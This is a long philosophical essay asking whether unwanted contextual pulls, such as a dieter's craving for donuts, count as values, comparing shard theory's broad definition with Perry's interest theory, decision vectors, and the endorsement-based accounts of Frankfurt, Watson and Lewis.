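# Do contextual pulls on choice count as values?

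## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

In the study of human action, a value is something that matters to a person and so guides what she does. Philosophers, psychologists and decision theorists disagree about how much the word covers. Their disagreement matters in practice for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, because many of its researchers describe their aim as giving machines human values. Two of them, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, hold that human values are influences on decision-making that were formed by past rewards and become active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, summarizes their view this way. On this account, which its proponents call shard theory, many small urges count as values, including some that are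 unwelcome to the people who have them.

Suppose a woman who is trying to eat less sugar is walking home hungry. She passes a donut shop and feels a tug towards the door, though she wishes she didn't. Does she value donuts?

The tug clearly makes her more likely to go into the shop, and she disapproves of it. It is a contextual pull, meaning an influence that makes an agent more or less likely to choose something and whose strength depends on the situation or on what the agent is thinking about. After dinner, for example, the same shop window might not tempt her. The open questions are whether the tug should be called a value and whether it matters what we call it.

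### The terms

A desire is a state that motivates someone towards something, whether or not she approves of it. Philosophers differ over what that state consists in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire a thing is to be disposed to take whatever steps one believes likely to bring it about. Someone can have this disposition without acting on it. In the entry's example, Janet still desires a mango even though she has none in the house and is unwilling to go shopping. On this theory, the woman who walks past the shop still desires a donut, because she would have gone in if her resolution had been weaker.

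The action test counts some dispositions as desires when they are not, as in Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player. He believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and this belief makes him so nervous that he is disposed to serve that way, though he has no desire to double-fault. Other theories therefore define desire by pleasure at the thought of the thing, by attention that keeps returning to apparent reasons for it, or by the role that representations of the thing play in reward-based learning. Her pull toward the donut probably counts as a desire on all of these theories. It is harder to count as one if desiring something means believing it good, because she believes that eating the donut would be bad for her. Stampe and Graham Oddie instead treat desire as an appearance of goodness, so a donut can look good to someone who judges otherwise, as a stick in water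 looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

Philosophers also use "pro attitudes" as a general term for cravings, wishes, goals and purposes, and they dispute whether these are all one kind of mental state or several. The disagreement about "value" is partly this older dispute in different words.

A preference ranks one option above another, whereas the woman can desire a donut without comparing it to anything. She may well prefer going home without a donut to going home with one, and keep that preference for as long as she feels the tug. If she then gives in, an observer could say either that she briefly preferred the donut or that she acted against her preference.

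A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences: u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. If "home without a donut" gets a 2 and "home with a donut" gets a 1, the numbers represent her ranking. When only the order matters, 20 and 3 would work just as well. The same numbers would also fit a neighbour who dislikes sweet things and walks past the shop untempted, so a utility function alone doesn't show what either person thought or felt.

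We must also choose how finely to divide outcomes. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), a post that introduced the theory to other alignment researchers, describes a utility function as an ordering over possible worlds that meets certain consistency conditions and is far too big for a brain to represent. One commenter thought this claimed too much. The theorems behind utility theory require coherent preferences over lotteries, which are gambles that give each outcome some probability, but they don't specify whether an outcome is a state of the world, a whole history of it or something else. A woman who wants a donut when hungry and refuses one when full has changed her ranking if "eating a donut" is a single outcome wherever it happens. If "eating a donut while hungry" is a separate outcome, she may have had one stable ranking all along.

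Context covers the circumstances of a choice, both outside and inside the chooser's head, such as the smell from the shop, the hour, the skipped lunch, and the article about diabetes she read that morning. Shard theorists use the word more narrowly, for the mental inputs that set off a circuit. Udell and Noosphere89 write in the Alignment Forum's entry on the theory that a reinforced circuit becomes more likely to trigger again when it receives similar cognitive inputs. Udell gives the example of a baby who happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue. The sugar activates reward circuitry he was born with, which strengthens whatever computations were running just beforehand. From then on, seeing a bright red disk tends to make him reach for it. If the woman's tug arose this way, the shop affects her only through what it brings to mind, and a vivid memory of a donut could tug at her in the office.

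Endorsement is an agent's approval, on reflection, of being moved by a given desire. The woman endorses her wish to eat less sugar but not the tug, which makes the tug a disowned craving, a desire that moves an agent who wishes not to have it. Psychologists call such a craving ego-dystonic. A desire can be strong without being endorsed, and for half a minute the disowned craving may be the strongest thing in her mind. People also act on the difference between what they want and what they approve of wanting, for example by going home by another street to avoid a temptation. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on Udell's post, pointed out that many people would erase their desires to eat junk food or to be selfish or cruel if they could, and that they already have mundane tricks for kicking bad habits.

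### Four readings of "human values"

Byrnes also thought the post should have used "desires" or "preferences" instead of "values". One reply acknowledged that the word had caused confusion and listed four things that "human values" might reasonably mean.

It might mean what all humans have ever cared about. Donuts are too recent and too local to qualify, but sweetness plausibly does, since a response to sugar seems to be innate. Oddly, the craving for sugar qualifies better on this reading than the wish to diet, because plenty of people have lived without any thought of cutting down on sugar.

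The phrase might instead mean the ethical consensus of humanity, or of some part of it. A religious community that condemns gluttony has a view about the donut, and most other groups probably have none. Either way, the woman's own state of mind is irrelevant, because her community's consensus would be the same if she had never felt the tug.

The other two readings concern one person at a time. On one, someone's values are the injunctions she would endorse in words. If asked, the woman would say that she ought to eat less sugar, but not that she ought to eat donuts. This is close to endorsement as defined above, but the two can differ. She might say she ought to eat less sugar because her doctor is in the room, and she might, on reflection, stand by things she has never put into words.

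The broadest reading on the list is "the cognitive artifacts inside each particular human that implement that human's valuing-of-X". The reply said that these include cases in which the person endorses the valuing in words, along with many other kinds of preference, both wanted and unwanted. On this reading, whatever produces the tug is among her values, and so is whatever produces her wish to be rid of it. The reply's writer took this to be what people working on shard theory generally mean. The definition is incomplete because it explains values in terms of "valuing" without explaining that word. It counts the tug's source as a value mainly because it includes unwanted preferences, and someone who thinks that valuing requires approval would reject their inclusion.

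### Three questions that a definition may answer

Arguments about the donut often run three questions together.

One question is what speakers mean when they call something a value. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Joe Edelman, who argues that people's values differ less than their conflicts suggest, said that people commonly mean perhaps three things by the word, including the slogans of political fights, such as equality or diversity. Wanting a donut is not a value in that political sense. Most speakers would probably say that the woman wants a donut, or feels like one, and would keep "values" for her health or her self-control. A survey could show that guess to be wrong, but it would settle only how people use the word.

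A different question is which concept best explains behaviour. Here the tug is hard to leave out, because the woman's resolution alone doesn't explain why she crosses the road before she reaches the shop, or why she gives in on days when she has missed lunch. Udell gives a similar example of a drinker who alternates between binges and carefully avoiding the bar. In his explanation, several of the drinker's shards (shard theory's name for the circuits that steer behaviour) keep a drinking shard inactive by steering him away from reminders of alcohol, and the drinking shard takes over once a reminder gets through.

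A good fit with one case is weak evidence, though. Udell also describes someone who turns down a place at a top law school for fear that life there would feed an egotistical streak. He finds this mysterious if people have fixed utility functions, but easy to understand if they consist of shards with competing ends. A commenter answered that almost any agent has reason to protect its present goals from change, so the refusal fits several theories equally well. A concept of value deserves credit as an explanation only if it predicts something that its rivals do not.

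A further question, that of weight, is which of a person's states should count when somebody else acts on her behalf. Suppose a friend or a software assistant does the woman's shopping. The tug is good evidence that she would eat donuts if the shopper bought them. Even a perfect prediction of her behaviour would not settle whether the shopper should buy them.

*Ethics is not geometry*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the same issue with reflexes. When the spinal cord makes a hand pull back without the cortex, the reflex explains the movement, but the essay doubts that it counts as a preference. The essay treats a ranking of Bach against Berg as a preference and not an instinct, and holds that preferences of this sort are the ones to care about in designing a friendly AI, one that serves human interests. Monkeys' fear of snakes is harder to classify. Monkeys learn to fear snakes more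 easily than flowers, but laboratory monkeys are not afraid of snakes, so the fear is neither purely instinctive nor purely learned. A craving for donuts seems similar, since it combines an inborn response to sugar with a person's history of particular shops and afternoons.

A definition can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. A definition that includes every urge may help a psychologist predict what the woman will buy but be a poor guide for the friend with the shopping list. One that includes only what she approves of may match ordinary speech but leave her detours unexplained. Objections can also fail by addressing the wrong task. "But the craving is what moved her" does not answer "Nobody calls a craving a value", which is a point about usage. The confusion does most harm when the question is what should be given weight. Someone may agree that an AI system should serve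 human values, thinking of health and friendship, and also agree that human values include every urge, thinking of the causes of behaviour. Together, the two statements appear to imply that the system should serve every urge, even if they never believed that.

### The definitions in dispute

Pope and Turner use the broad definition, under which every contextual pull is a value, whether or not the agent approves of it. Under the narrow definition, only what the agent endorses, or would endorse on reflection, is a value. Decision theorists favour a third definition, under which an agent's values are what a stable utility function represents.

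The woman outside the shop values donuts under the broad definition but not under the narrow one. For the decision theorist, the answer depends on whether she prefers going home with a donut to going home without one, and on whether her preference is the same at the shop door as at breakfast.

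## The broad definition: every contextual influence on a decision is a value

Pope and Turner define a value as "a contextual influence on decision-making" in an appendix to their 2022 essay setting out shard theory. Their examples involve a friend, a homeless person, a crush and a donut. To fill in the details, suppose someone stays at a party for another hour because her friend is there. On the way home she meets a homeless person and gives away money she would otherwise have kept. She tells more jokes than usual when her crush is in the room, and she buys a donut because she happens to pass the shop.

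She probably regards these pulls very differently. She approves of the pull towards her friend, may find the crush embarrassing, and would gladly be rid of the urge for donuts. Pope and Turner count all four as values anyway, because each one changes what she is likely to do. Influences that push a person away from something count too. One defender of the definition says he may have a value against taking COVID tests, because he once tested positive and realized he would have to isolate alone. He admits using the word so broadly has a real drawback.

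The definition also excludes some values that people claim to have. If a man says that charity matters, but the thought of it never makes him more likely to give or to do anything else, then charity is not one of his values. Most people would probably agree with that, even if they resist the conclusion about donuts.

### How a baby comes to value juice

Pope and Turner's account of where values come from assumes that the cortex starts out with mostly random local wiring, that it learns by predicting what it will sense next, and that simple inborn circuits, such as one for sugar, strengthen the mental activity that led up to a reward. Credit assignment is the process that determines which activity to strengthen.

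If this is right, genes can't directly make anyone care about juice pouches. They could build a sugar detector, because every tongue works in much the same way. But each brain has to learn the concept of a juice pouch for itself, and genes can't specify in advance where the brain will store it, so a baby has to learn to like juice pouches through experience.

Like the baby with the lollipop, she first gets some juice into her mouth by luck. After some repetitions, she has a reflex to reach for a pouch when one is in front of her.

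That reflex doesn't help when the pouch is behind her. But she has also been learning a world model, a set of internal predictions about how things are and what would happen if she moved. It predicts that turning round will bring the pouch into view. If she turns, finds the pouch and drinks, the reward strengthens both the turning and the use of the prediction that prompted it. From then on her behaviour depends on where she expects the pouch to be as well as on what she can see.

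In time the baby can combine several predictions into a crude plan, and then her plans start to conflict. Suppose there is juice on one side of the room and a friendly adult on the other. If she kept turning from one to the other, she would reach neither, so learning tends to weed out this dithering. Pope and Turner call the process that replaces it "bidding". When her juice-related circuits are active, they make her more likely to carry out plans that her world model predicts will end in juice, and perhaps less likely to carry out plans that won't. Other circuits do the same for the adult. "Bid" is only a name for this effect on a plan's probability. Pope and Turner don't claim that anything in the baby's head runs an auction, and they deny that shards are full agents.

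The juice-shard is the whole collection of these reflexes and pushes. In general, a shard consists of the contextually activated computations that grew out of similar past reinforcement, in this case sugar rewards from drinking juice. CHAI gives a parallel example about friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, her reward circuitry responds, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This creates a contextual influence that pulls her towards the friend.

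Pope and Turner argue that the baby ends up wanting juice rather than reward, even though reward does all the strengthening in this story. Credit assignment strengthens the computations that helped bring about the reward, and those were about the pouch and how to get to it. Reward can't strengthen the thought "this will set off my sugar circuit", because the baby doesn't know she has a sugar circuit and so never had that thought.

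They consider an adult juice-lover who is offered a wire in his brain that would stimulate the sugar circuit directly, a procedure known as wireheading. His world model predicts that he would drink less juice afterwards, so his juice-shard weighs against the operation, even though the wire would produce more reward than juice ever did. On this account, reward shapes what people want, but they don't come to want reward itself.

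The argument is more convincing for babies than for adults. A woman outside a donut shop may well think "that would feel good". If she then eats the donut, credit assignment should strengthen that thought along with her thoughts about donuts, and over the years she could develop a pull towards pleasure in general. Pope and Turner seem to allow for this, because they add to their definition the caveat that an urge to eat a donut may come from a social shard or a hedonic one.

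The caveat distinguishes an urge from its source. Suppose the woman wants a donut at work because her colleagues are all having one, and would have wanted a carrot just as much if they had been eating carrots. Her urge influences her decision, so it is a value under the broad definition. But saying "she values donuts" would be misleading, and a friend who brought a box of them to her home might find that she cared little for them. To find out which shard an urge comes from, one has to change the circumstances and see whether the urge persists.

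The learning story has some support. *shard theory is it true for humans*, which compares the theory with work in psychology and neuroscience, finds that shard theory's emphasis on context resembles known types of learning such as conditioning. It also objects that the theory ignores top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local than the juice story implies. A decision to give up meat, for example, might change how someone responds to dozens of dishes at once, including some she has never tasted.

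Learning from reward alone also doesn't seem to explain some behaviour. Salt-starved rats approach signals of extremely salty water, and many mammals groom and protect their first young straight after giving birth, though they have never done so before. A defender of shard theory has conceded that inborn mechanisms predict both behaviours better than a version of the theory that relies on learning alone.

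The definition does not depend on the learning story being true. It mentions influence and context but not reward, so a new mother's pull towards her baby is a value whether hormones or past rewards produced it. CHAI's summary combines the definition and the story when it describes values as influences formed by reinforcement events, but someone could accept either one and reject the other. Pope and Turner's argument for the definition takes only the idea of bidding from the story of the baby.

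### The type-correctness argument

Turner proposed the name "shard" when he concluded that human values have the "type signature" of contextually activated influences on decisions. The term "type signature" comes from programming, where a program that needs a piece of text will fail if it gets a number, even an accurate one. A definition is type-correct if it assigns the thing it defines to the right kind of object.

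Pope and Turner claim that their definition is type-correct and that defining values as a utility function is not. Their argument, in Appendix A.2 of the essay, has three premises:

1. A person can value donuts without wanting to keep that influence on her decisions, so it makes sense for her to want her values to change.
2. Values bid for options, whereas a utility function grades them.
3. Values vary with context, whereas a utility function is constant.

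They conclude that a value is an influence on choice and not a utility function.

Bidding and grading differ in what happens while someone decides. The tug outside the donut shop brings the idea of going in to the woman's mind and makes her more likely to do it. A utility function doesn't bring any option to mind, and some further process has to compare its numbers and choose. The tug also comes and goes with her hunger, whereas a utility function that ranks going home without a donut above going home with one does so at all times. Decision theorists have replies to both points, which depend on how finely they divide outcomes and on what they take a utility function to represent.

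Even if all three premises are true, they don't rule out the broad definition's other rival, the narrow definition, which counts only endorsed influences as values and isn't a claim about utility functions. The woman's wish to stay healthy also bids, since it makes her more likely to cross the road before she reaches the shop. It also varies with context, and was stronger than usual on the morning she read about diabetes. Yet she endorses it. So someone could agree that values are influences on choice, and that they bid and vary, and still accept the narrow definition. The claim about wanting one's values to change is the only part of the argument that might count against it.

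### Wanting to be rid of a value

That claim describes real behavior. Pope and Turner mention a person who skips the sweets aisle in a supermarket to avoid temptation. This shopper is like the woman who crosses the road before she reaches the donut shop.

The shopper's case shows that being moved by a desire and endorsing it are different states, since she is in one without the other. People who prefer the narrow definition define values by endorsement, which would be pointless if people endorsed everything that moved them, so they need this distinction at least as much as Pope and Turner do. Since both sides accept the distinction, it can't settle which of the two states we should call valuing.

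The argument about the donut shopper looks stronger than it is because of its wording. Its premise, that someone can value donuts without wanting to keep that influence, already applies the word "value" to a craving the person doesn't want to keep. A defender of the narrow definition would accept every fact about the shopper but say that someone can crave donuts without wanting to keep the craving. The broad definition needs a further reason to call that craving a value, and the premise doesn't give one.

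The way people talk about changing their values may support the broad definition a little. People say things like "I wish I cared less about money". If caring about something is valuing it, then under the broad definition the speaker wishes she held one of her values less strongly. The sentence is harder to interpret under the narrow definition. If she doesn't endorse her interest in money, then money isn't one of her values, and she must be talking about a desire or about something she endorses only in part. But this is evidence about usage, and some usage counts against the broad definition. People also say "I don't value donuts, I just crave them", which is a contradiction under that definition.

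The premise also counts less against utility functions than it first appears to. Suppose the woman assigns 3 to going home with neither donut nor craving, 2 to going home with the craving but no donut, and 1 to eating the donut. These numbers describe someone who would gladly take a pill that removed the craving, so a utility function can represent a wish to change. It treats the craving as a nuisance rather than one of her values. Pope and Turner would object to that, but their objection works only if we already accept that cravings are values.

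### Perry's theory of interest

Turner asks in a footnote whether philosophers already had this definition, and they had much of it. In *The Definition of Value*, a paper he read to the American Philosophical Association in December 1914, the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry argued that a thing has value to the extent that it fulfils an interest. He counted any liking or disliking as an interest, including a mere disposition to like or dislike. Interests could be momentary or permanent, inborn or acquired, and could conflict with one another. "To like or dislike an object is to create that object's value," he wrote. His book *General Theory of Value* (1926) gave an even simpler and broader definition, in which anything has value if anyone takes any interest in it.

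So Perry would have agreed that a donut has value for a hungry woman who disapproves of eating it. He also thought that value changes with circumstances. In a later lecture, *Gradation, Integration, and Mutation*, he observed that food gains and loses value as hunger rises and falls. He also described something like bidding, in which a person's interests compete for her limited energy. On his account, an interest's strength is its precedence in this competition, and a strong interest may use little energy itself if it stops the others from using theirs.

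Perry and the shard theorists also agree that people mostly want things other than an inner signal. Perry was arguing against hedonists, who identify good with pleasure. He pointed out that liking has an object, that the amount of pleasure doesn't match the degree of liking, and that people sometimes seek pain or avoid pleasure. Pope and Turner reach a similar conclusion about juice and reward, but they base it on a theory of learning, which Perry's paper lacks.

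For Perry, the donut has value because the woman likes it, whereas for Pope and Turner the value is the influence itself, which is in her head. Suppose she feels the tug but walks past the shop. In Perry's 1914 version, value requires fulfilment, so the uneaten donut never acquires the value that eating it would have given it, although she may have enjoyed imagining it. On Pope and Turner's account, she had the value all along, but stronger bids outweighed it.

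Perry's account also helps explain how someone can want to lose a value. He held that a liking can't be its own object, but another interest can still have that liking as its object. The woman's craving gives the donut positive value, and her wish to be rid of the craving gives the craving negative value. Pope and Turner describe her as wanting her values to change. In Perry's terms, she wants her interests to change so that donuts no longer have value for her.

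Perry's theory is narrower in another respect, because it requires somebody to like or dislike something. Slow music might make a shopper linger without her liking, disliking or noticing it. The effect is a contextual influence on her decisions, so it is a value if we take Pope and Turner's wording literally. If we add CHAI's condition that reinforcement must have formed the influence, whether it is a value depends on how she came to respond to slow music. Perry would say there is no value here unless the music engages an interest of hers.

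Perry's paper gives a reason for putting passing impulses and considered commitments under one heading, though it gives none for the premise about wanting to change. He discusses a proposal close to the narrow definition, that only what satisfies the whole self has value, once every interest has been considered. Perry asks why that kind of satisfaction should take precedence over satisfying a momentary impulse, and the only answer he can find is that it fulfils more interests. The woman's diet serves her health, her promise to her doctor and her hopes for old age, while the donut serves one craving. But if more fulfilment is better, each piece of fulfilment must already be good, so people who want to restrict the word "value" are relying on the broad definition without noticing.

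This is a better argument than the one from type-correctness, but it depends on there being no other answer to Perry's question. A defender of the narrow definition will answer that the considered commitment belongs to the woman, or represents her, in a way that the craving doesn't. Take the case of a gambler whose craving is strong and has lasted for years, and who has arranged his job and friendships around it. His wish to stop is faint and comes to him only late at night. If we add up his interests, gambling might well have the higher total, yet many people would say that the faint wish shows what he really values.

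Perry could answer that the sum is incomplete, because the gambling frustrates many other interests, including those of the gambler's family. In his lecture, he lists seven ways of comparing interests: preference, intensity, strength, duration, number, enlightenment and inclusiveness. The interest in gambling could be stronger than the interests it frustrates but less inclusive. We then have to decide which comparison matters most. If we choose inclusiveness because it gives the right answer about the gambler, we already had a view about which of his interests should take priority, and Perry wanted the sum to explain that view.

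Perry also answered the objection that people don't use the word this way. The British philosopher G. E. Moore had objected that we can call a thing good without having anyone's interest in mind. Perry replied that no definition matches usage perfectly, and that analysing a complex thing always reveals structure that speakers had overlooked. That is fair, but it shows only that a definition may depart from usage. The departure still needs a justification, and Perry believed that his had one, because the notion of interest gave the best systematic description of what the sciences of value study.

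One of his footnotes comes closer to shard theory than his own definition does. It cites *Social Value*, a book by a Dr. Anderson, for the view that "the test of a value is its influence upon activity". A test isn't quite a definition, since a thermometer reading can show a fever without being the fever. Still, the idea of looking for values in what changes behaviour existed in 1914.

### Decision vectors

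Philosophers of science have gone further and used "value" for the influences themselves. In *Values in science*, Elliott and Korf (2024) complain that the concept of a value has remained ambiguous through decades of argument about whether scientists' values should affect their conclusions. They find that their colleagues use the word for four different things: criteria for choosing between theories, causal factors that influence scientists, beliefs or attitudes about what is desirable, and the desirable things themselves. Perry's account is closest to the last, except that he counts whatever anyone happens to like. Shard theory's account belongs with the causal factors.

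Elliott and Korf draw the causal concept from the philosopher Helen Zhao, who in 2022 described an account of values as "decision vectors", meaning "factors that play some causal role in scientific decision-making". She borrowed the term from Miriam Solomon, who had used it in models that give each influence a direction and a size. In Zhao's example, a scientist might pursue a theory because it makes accurate predictions, because it is good for her job security, or for both reasons. Both considerations are values in this sense, whether or not she approves of the second.

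Zhao's definition clearly resembles Pope and Turner's. However, a shard has to be a set of computations in someone's brain, whereas Elliott and Korf say that professional culture and organizational climate can count as causal factors. They note that the concept could be restricted to psychological causes, but that people who use it generally don't do this. A decision vector also doesn't have to come from past rewards or vary in strength with context. Zhao's category is therefore even wider than Pope and Turner's, and it includes no theory of how the influences arise.

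Zhao may not favour the account. Elliott and Korf write that she proposes it, but *The Nature of Values in Science* (2022), a conference abstract that appears to be hers, recommends treating values as goals instead of decision vectors. Its reason is that values interact with so many other causes that it is hard in practice to measure how much any one value contributed to a scientist's choice. Anyone who tried to infer a person's shards from her behaviour would face the same problem. When the woman finally buys a donut, her hunger, the smell, the company and the time of day have all influenced her choice.

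Elliott and Korf think the causal concept of values suits a historian who wants to list everything that shaped a scientific debate, but that it lumps together things that may need separate treatment, such as a scientist's biases and her ethical commitments. They observe that people usually think of attitudes about what is desirable as fairly stable commitments that they would endorse on reflection, while other causal factors needn't involve any such commitment.

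They give an example, which they credit to Ahmad Elabbar, of a company that has an interest in polluting a river and residents whose health would suffer. A regulator who calls both the company's interest and the residents' concern "values" may conclude that her job is to weigh one against the other. If she used separate words for them, she would at least have to ask whether the company's interest should count at all.

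The causal concept also changes what one can do about a value. Elliott and Korf say that ethical argument is a good way to assess beliefs about what is desirable, but that it is much less useful for influences nobody has consciously considered. For those, they point to the philosopher Helen Longino, who recommends bringing together people with different perspectives, because they can notice influences that a scientist has missed in her own work. The woman outside the donut shop has a similar difficulty, though she knows what is influencing her. A good argument might change her mind about dieting but would probably do little to weaken the tug, so she crosses the road.

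## The narrow definition: a value is something the agent endorses

Perry asked why a considered commitment should take precedence over a momentary impulse. In the gambler's case, many people would answer that his faint wish to stop is more truly his own than the craving he has arranged his life around. Several philosophers of action have tried to explain what "his own" could mean here, since he has both desires. The narrow definition needs such an explanation, because calling the wish a value but not the craving is arbitrary unless the wish has some special standing.

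### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known explanation in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). In his terms, a first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Someone has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to move her all the way to action.

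Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats narcotics addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor wants to desire the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he may sensibly arrange things so that he can't. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition in favour of the drug.

Frankfurt then imagines three addicts with the same physiological condition, all of whom take the drug. One hates his addiction and fights it with everything he can think of. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Because he sides with that desire, he can meaningfully call the craving a force other than his own. Another addict is a "wanton", someone with no second-order volitions. He may be clever about obtaining the drug and may have some desire to abstain, but he doesn't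 care which desire moves him. The third is willing. He is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade.

Under the broad definition all three men value the drug, because each feels a strong pull towards it. Frankfurt identifies a difference between them that the strength of the pull doesn't show. He stipulates what his addicts are like, so experiments are needed to find out whether real addicts resemble them.

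Frankfurt was explaining free will and what it is to be a person, but others have used his idea to explain valuing. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) sets out a version that includes a condition Frankfurt added later. A desire is the agent's own if she wants it to lead to action and is satisfied with wanting this, meaning she has no higher-level aversion to wanting it. She values the objects of these desires.

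By this test, the woman outside the donut shop values eating less sugar but doesn't value donuts. A friend who likes having a weakness for donuts, and would be sorry to lose it, does value them. So whether someone values donuts depends on whether they endorse their desire for them. Byrnes makes a similar distinction in a remark about erasing unwanted desires.

The test doesn't require good judgement. Frankfurt allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought, and he calls them evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. This raises the question of why such volitions should have any authority.

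In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked whether someone could be as indifferent to his second-order volitions as the wanton is to which of his first-order desires wins. Second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so including them in a conflict adds contenders without giving any of them a special place. A third-order desire in favour of one of them would be one more contender, and the same would be true at every higher order. Philosophers call this the regress objection.

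Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote that nothing but common sense and "perhaps, a saving fatigue" keeps a person from moving to ever higher orders of desire. He answered that a decisive commitment to a first-order desire "resounds" through all the higher orders at once. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work can properly refuse to consider whether he wants to want this.

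Watson thought this reply was either arbitrary or self-defeating. If "decisive" only means that the person declines to consider desires of a still higher order, he might as well have stopped one order lower. If the commitment itself accounts for the endorsement, the orders of desire are unnecessary. People can commit themselves directly to a course of action without taking any view of their own desires, and Watson thought they usually do.

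### Judging a thing worth having

Watson distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it by where the desire comes from. He contrasts Hume's view, that we use reason to work out what is true and how to get what we want, with Plato's view that we also use it to judge what is good, and that these judgments can motivate us. If Plato is roughly right, people have at least two independent sources of motivation. Some desires come from judging a thing worth having, while others come from appetite or emotion and would persist whatever the person judged.

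In one of Watson's examples, a mother is bathing her screaming child and suddenly feels like drowning it. In another, a squash player who is losing badly wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet. According to Watson, the mother gives the drowning no value at all, not even a small one outweighed by the enormous value she gives the child's life.

This contradicts Perry, as Watson points out in a footnote. For Perry, any interest in a thing gives it some value, so acting on the mother's urge must have a little value, which other interests outweigh. Anyone who thinks this misdescribes the mother has a reason to reject Perry's definition, and the same reason applies to Pope and Turner's.

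Watson thinks that a person can be estranged even from a lasting desire. This matters because a defender of the broad definition could dismiss cases like the mother's as freakish, and Watson agrees that they may be rare. He imagines a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and compares him with a celibate who thinks sex is good but gives it up for a life he considers more fulfilling. Unlike the celibate, the man thinks he loses nothing by abstaining.

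Watson argues that because frustration is unpleasant, the estranged man has a reason to get rid of his desire, but a tranquilizer or a cold shower would do that as well as satisfying it. This suggests a test for the donut case. If the woman would be just as happy with a pill that ended her craving, she wants relief and doesn't value donuts. If she would feel she had lost something by taking the pill, she values them a little.

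Testing for genuine attraction is simpler than testing for endorsement, but it gives different results. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being genuinely attracted to a thing from wanting it in a merely behavioural sense, as when someone is for whatever reason disposed to try to get it. The mother may have only the behavioural kind of want. But the squash player could find the thought of hitting his opponent very attractive, and the woman on her diet is certainly attracted by the donut, so both of their desires would pass the attraction test.

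Watson also doesn't sort desires by their objects. A person may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished, or because she enjoys eating, and a single desire may have all three sources. He also thinks that people value some activities only because they have appetites. Most of us would feel a loss if we never got hungry and lived on tasteless capsules. Someone who values eating in this way values it when food appeals to her, so what she values depends partly on context. Variation with context therefore doesn't show that something is a mere urge.

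Some pulls that sound like values fail Watson's test. A man raised to believe that divorce is wicked may feel guilty at the thought of leaving his wife, though he no longer sees any justification for staying. Watson treats this aversion like an appetite because it persists independently of the man's judgement. The narrow definition can therefore exclude feelings of guilt as well as cravings.

On Watson's account, an agent's values are the principles and ends that he would articulate, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. The moment has to be cool because desires can bias judgement while they last. At the shop door, the woman may sincerely think that a donut would do her good today, although she thought otherwise at breakfast and will again by evening.

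Watson admits that crediting most people with a coherent plan of life is something of a fiction, but he thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend. He also requires these to have some influence on conduct. If a supposed evaluation never inclined someone to act in suitable circumstances, that would count against its being his evaluation. Watson, Pope and Turner would therefore agree about the man who says charity matters but is never moved by the thought of it.

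### When judgement fails to motivate

Watson assumes that to think a thing good is also to want it. The philosopher Michael Stocker doubted assumptions of this kind, observing that through tiredness, illness or despair a person may see all the good there is to be won and lack any desire to pursue it. Michael Smith discusses this passage in his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989). He argues that the link between judgement and desire holds unless something like depression interferes, and that a person in whom it fails is to that extent irrational. This preserves the link as a standard for rational people but leaves open whether the depressed person still values what she has stopped wanting.

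David Lewis, the American philosopher who shared the symposium with Smith, defined valuing something as desiring to desire it. His example is a thoughtful addict who desires his euphoric daze and hates himself for it. The addict doesn't desire an ordinary, sober state of mind, but he wishes he did, so he values sobriety. By this definition, a depressed woman who no longer wants to see her friends, but wishes she did, still values their company.

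Frankfurt's account doesn't give this result. He notes that a person can want a desire to be effective only if she already has it, so the depressed woman can't have a second-order volition in favour of seeing her friends until she has some desire to see them.

Lewis's wider definition implies that Frankfurt's doctor values the drug, because he desires to desire it. That seems wrong, since he wants the craving only to understand his patients. One could restrict the definition to people who want a desire for its own sake. That would exclude the doctor, but it might also exclude the woman on her diet, if she wants to want vegetables only because they will keep her healthy. She would then value health and not vegetables, which is perhaps the right conclusion.

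Lewis used this account of valuing to define a value. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009), a later reprint of the paper, says that a thing of the right kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis then has to specify who "we" are and which conditions are ideal. He said the conditions must include the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing that a person could have.

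What the woman values is a different question from what we would value. Her second-order desires determine whether she values donuts, but not whether donuts are a value. In *Desiring to Desire*, Pigden traces both ideas to Bertrand Russell, who suggested in 1897 that good is what we desire to desire. Russell seems to have meant each individual's desires, whereas Lewis was closer to defining value by what a community would desire to desire.

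Perry had to answer G. E. Moore's objection to defining good by anyone's interest, and Moore attacked Russell's definition too. In Pigden's reconstruction, Moore argues that someone can know that we desire to desire a thing and still sensibly ask whether it is good. If "good" just meant "what we desire to desire", every competent speaker would see on reflection that the question was silly. So the two expressions differ in meaning. Moore took the meaning of a predicate to be the property it stands for, so he concluded that they stand for different properties.

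Later philosophers doubted two of the steps. Expressions with different meanings can stand for the same property, and a correct analysis need not be obvious to everyone who understands the words. If it had to be, no analysis could be informative. Pigden thinks a weaker version of the argument still succeeds against Lewis. Even if he is right, the argument is about what makes things good, so someone could accept Moore's conclusion and still hold that a person values whatever she desires to desire.

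### Policies, emotions and lasting goals

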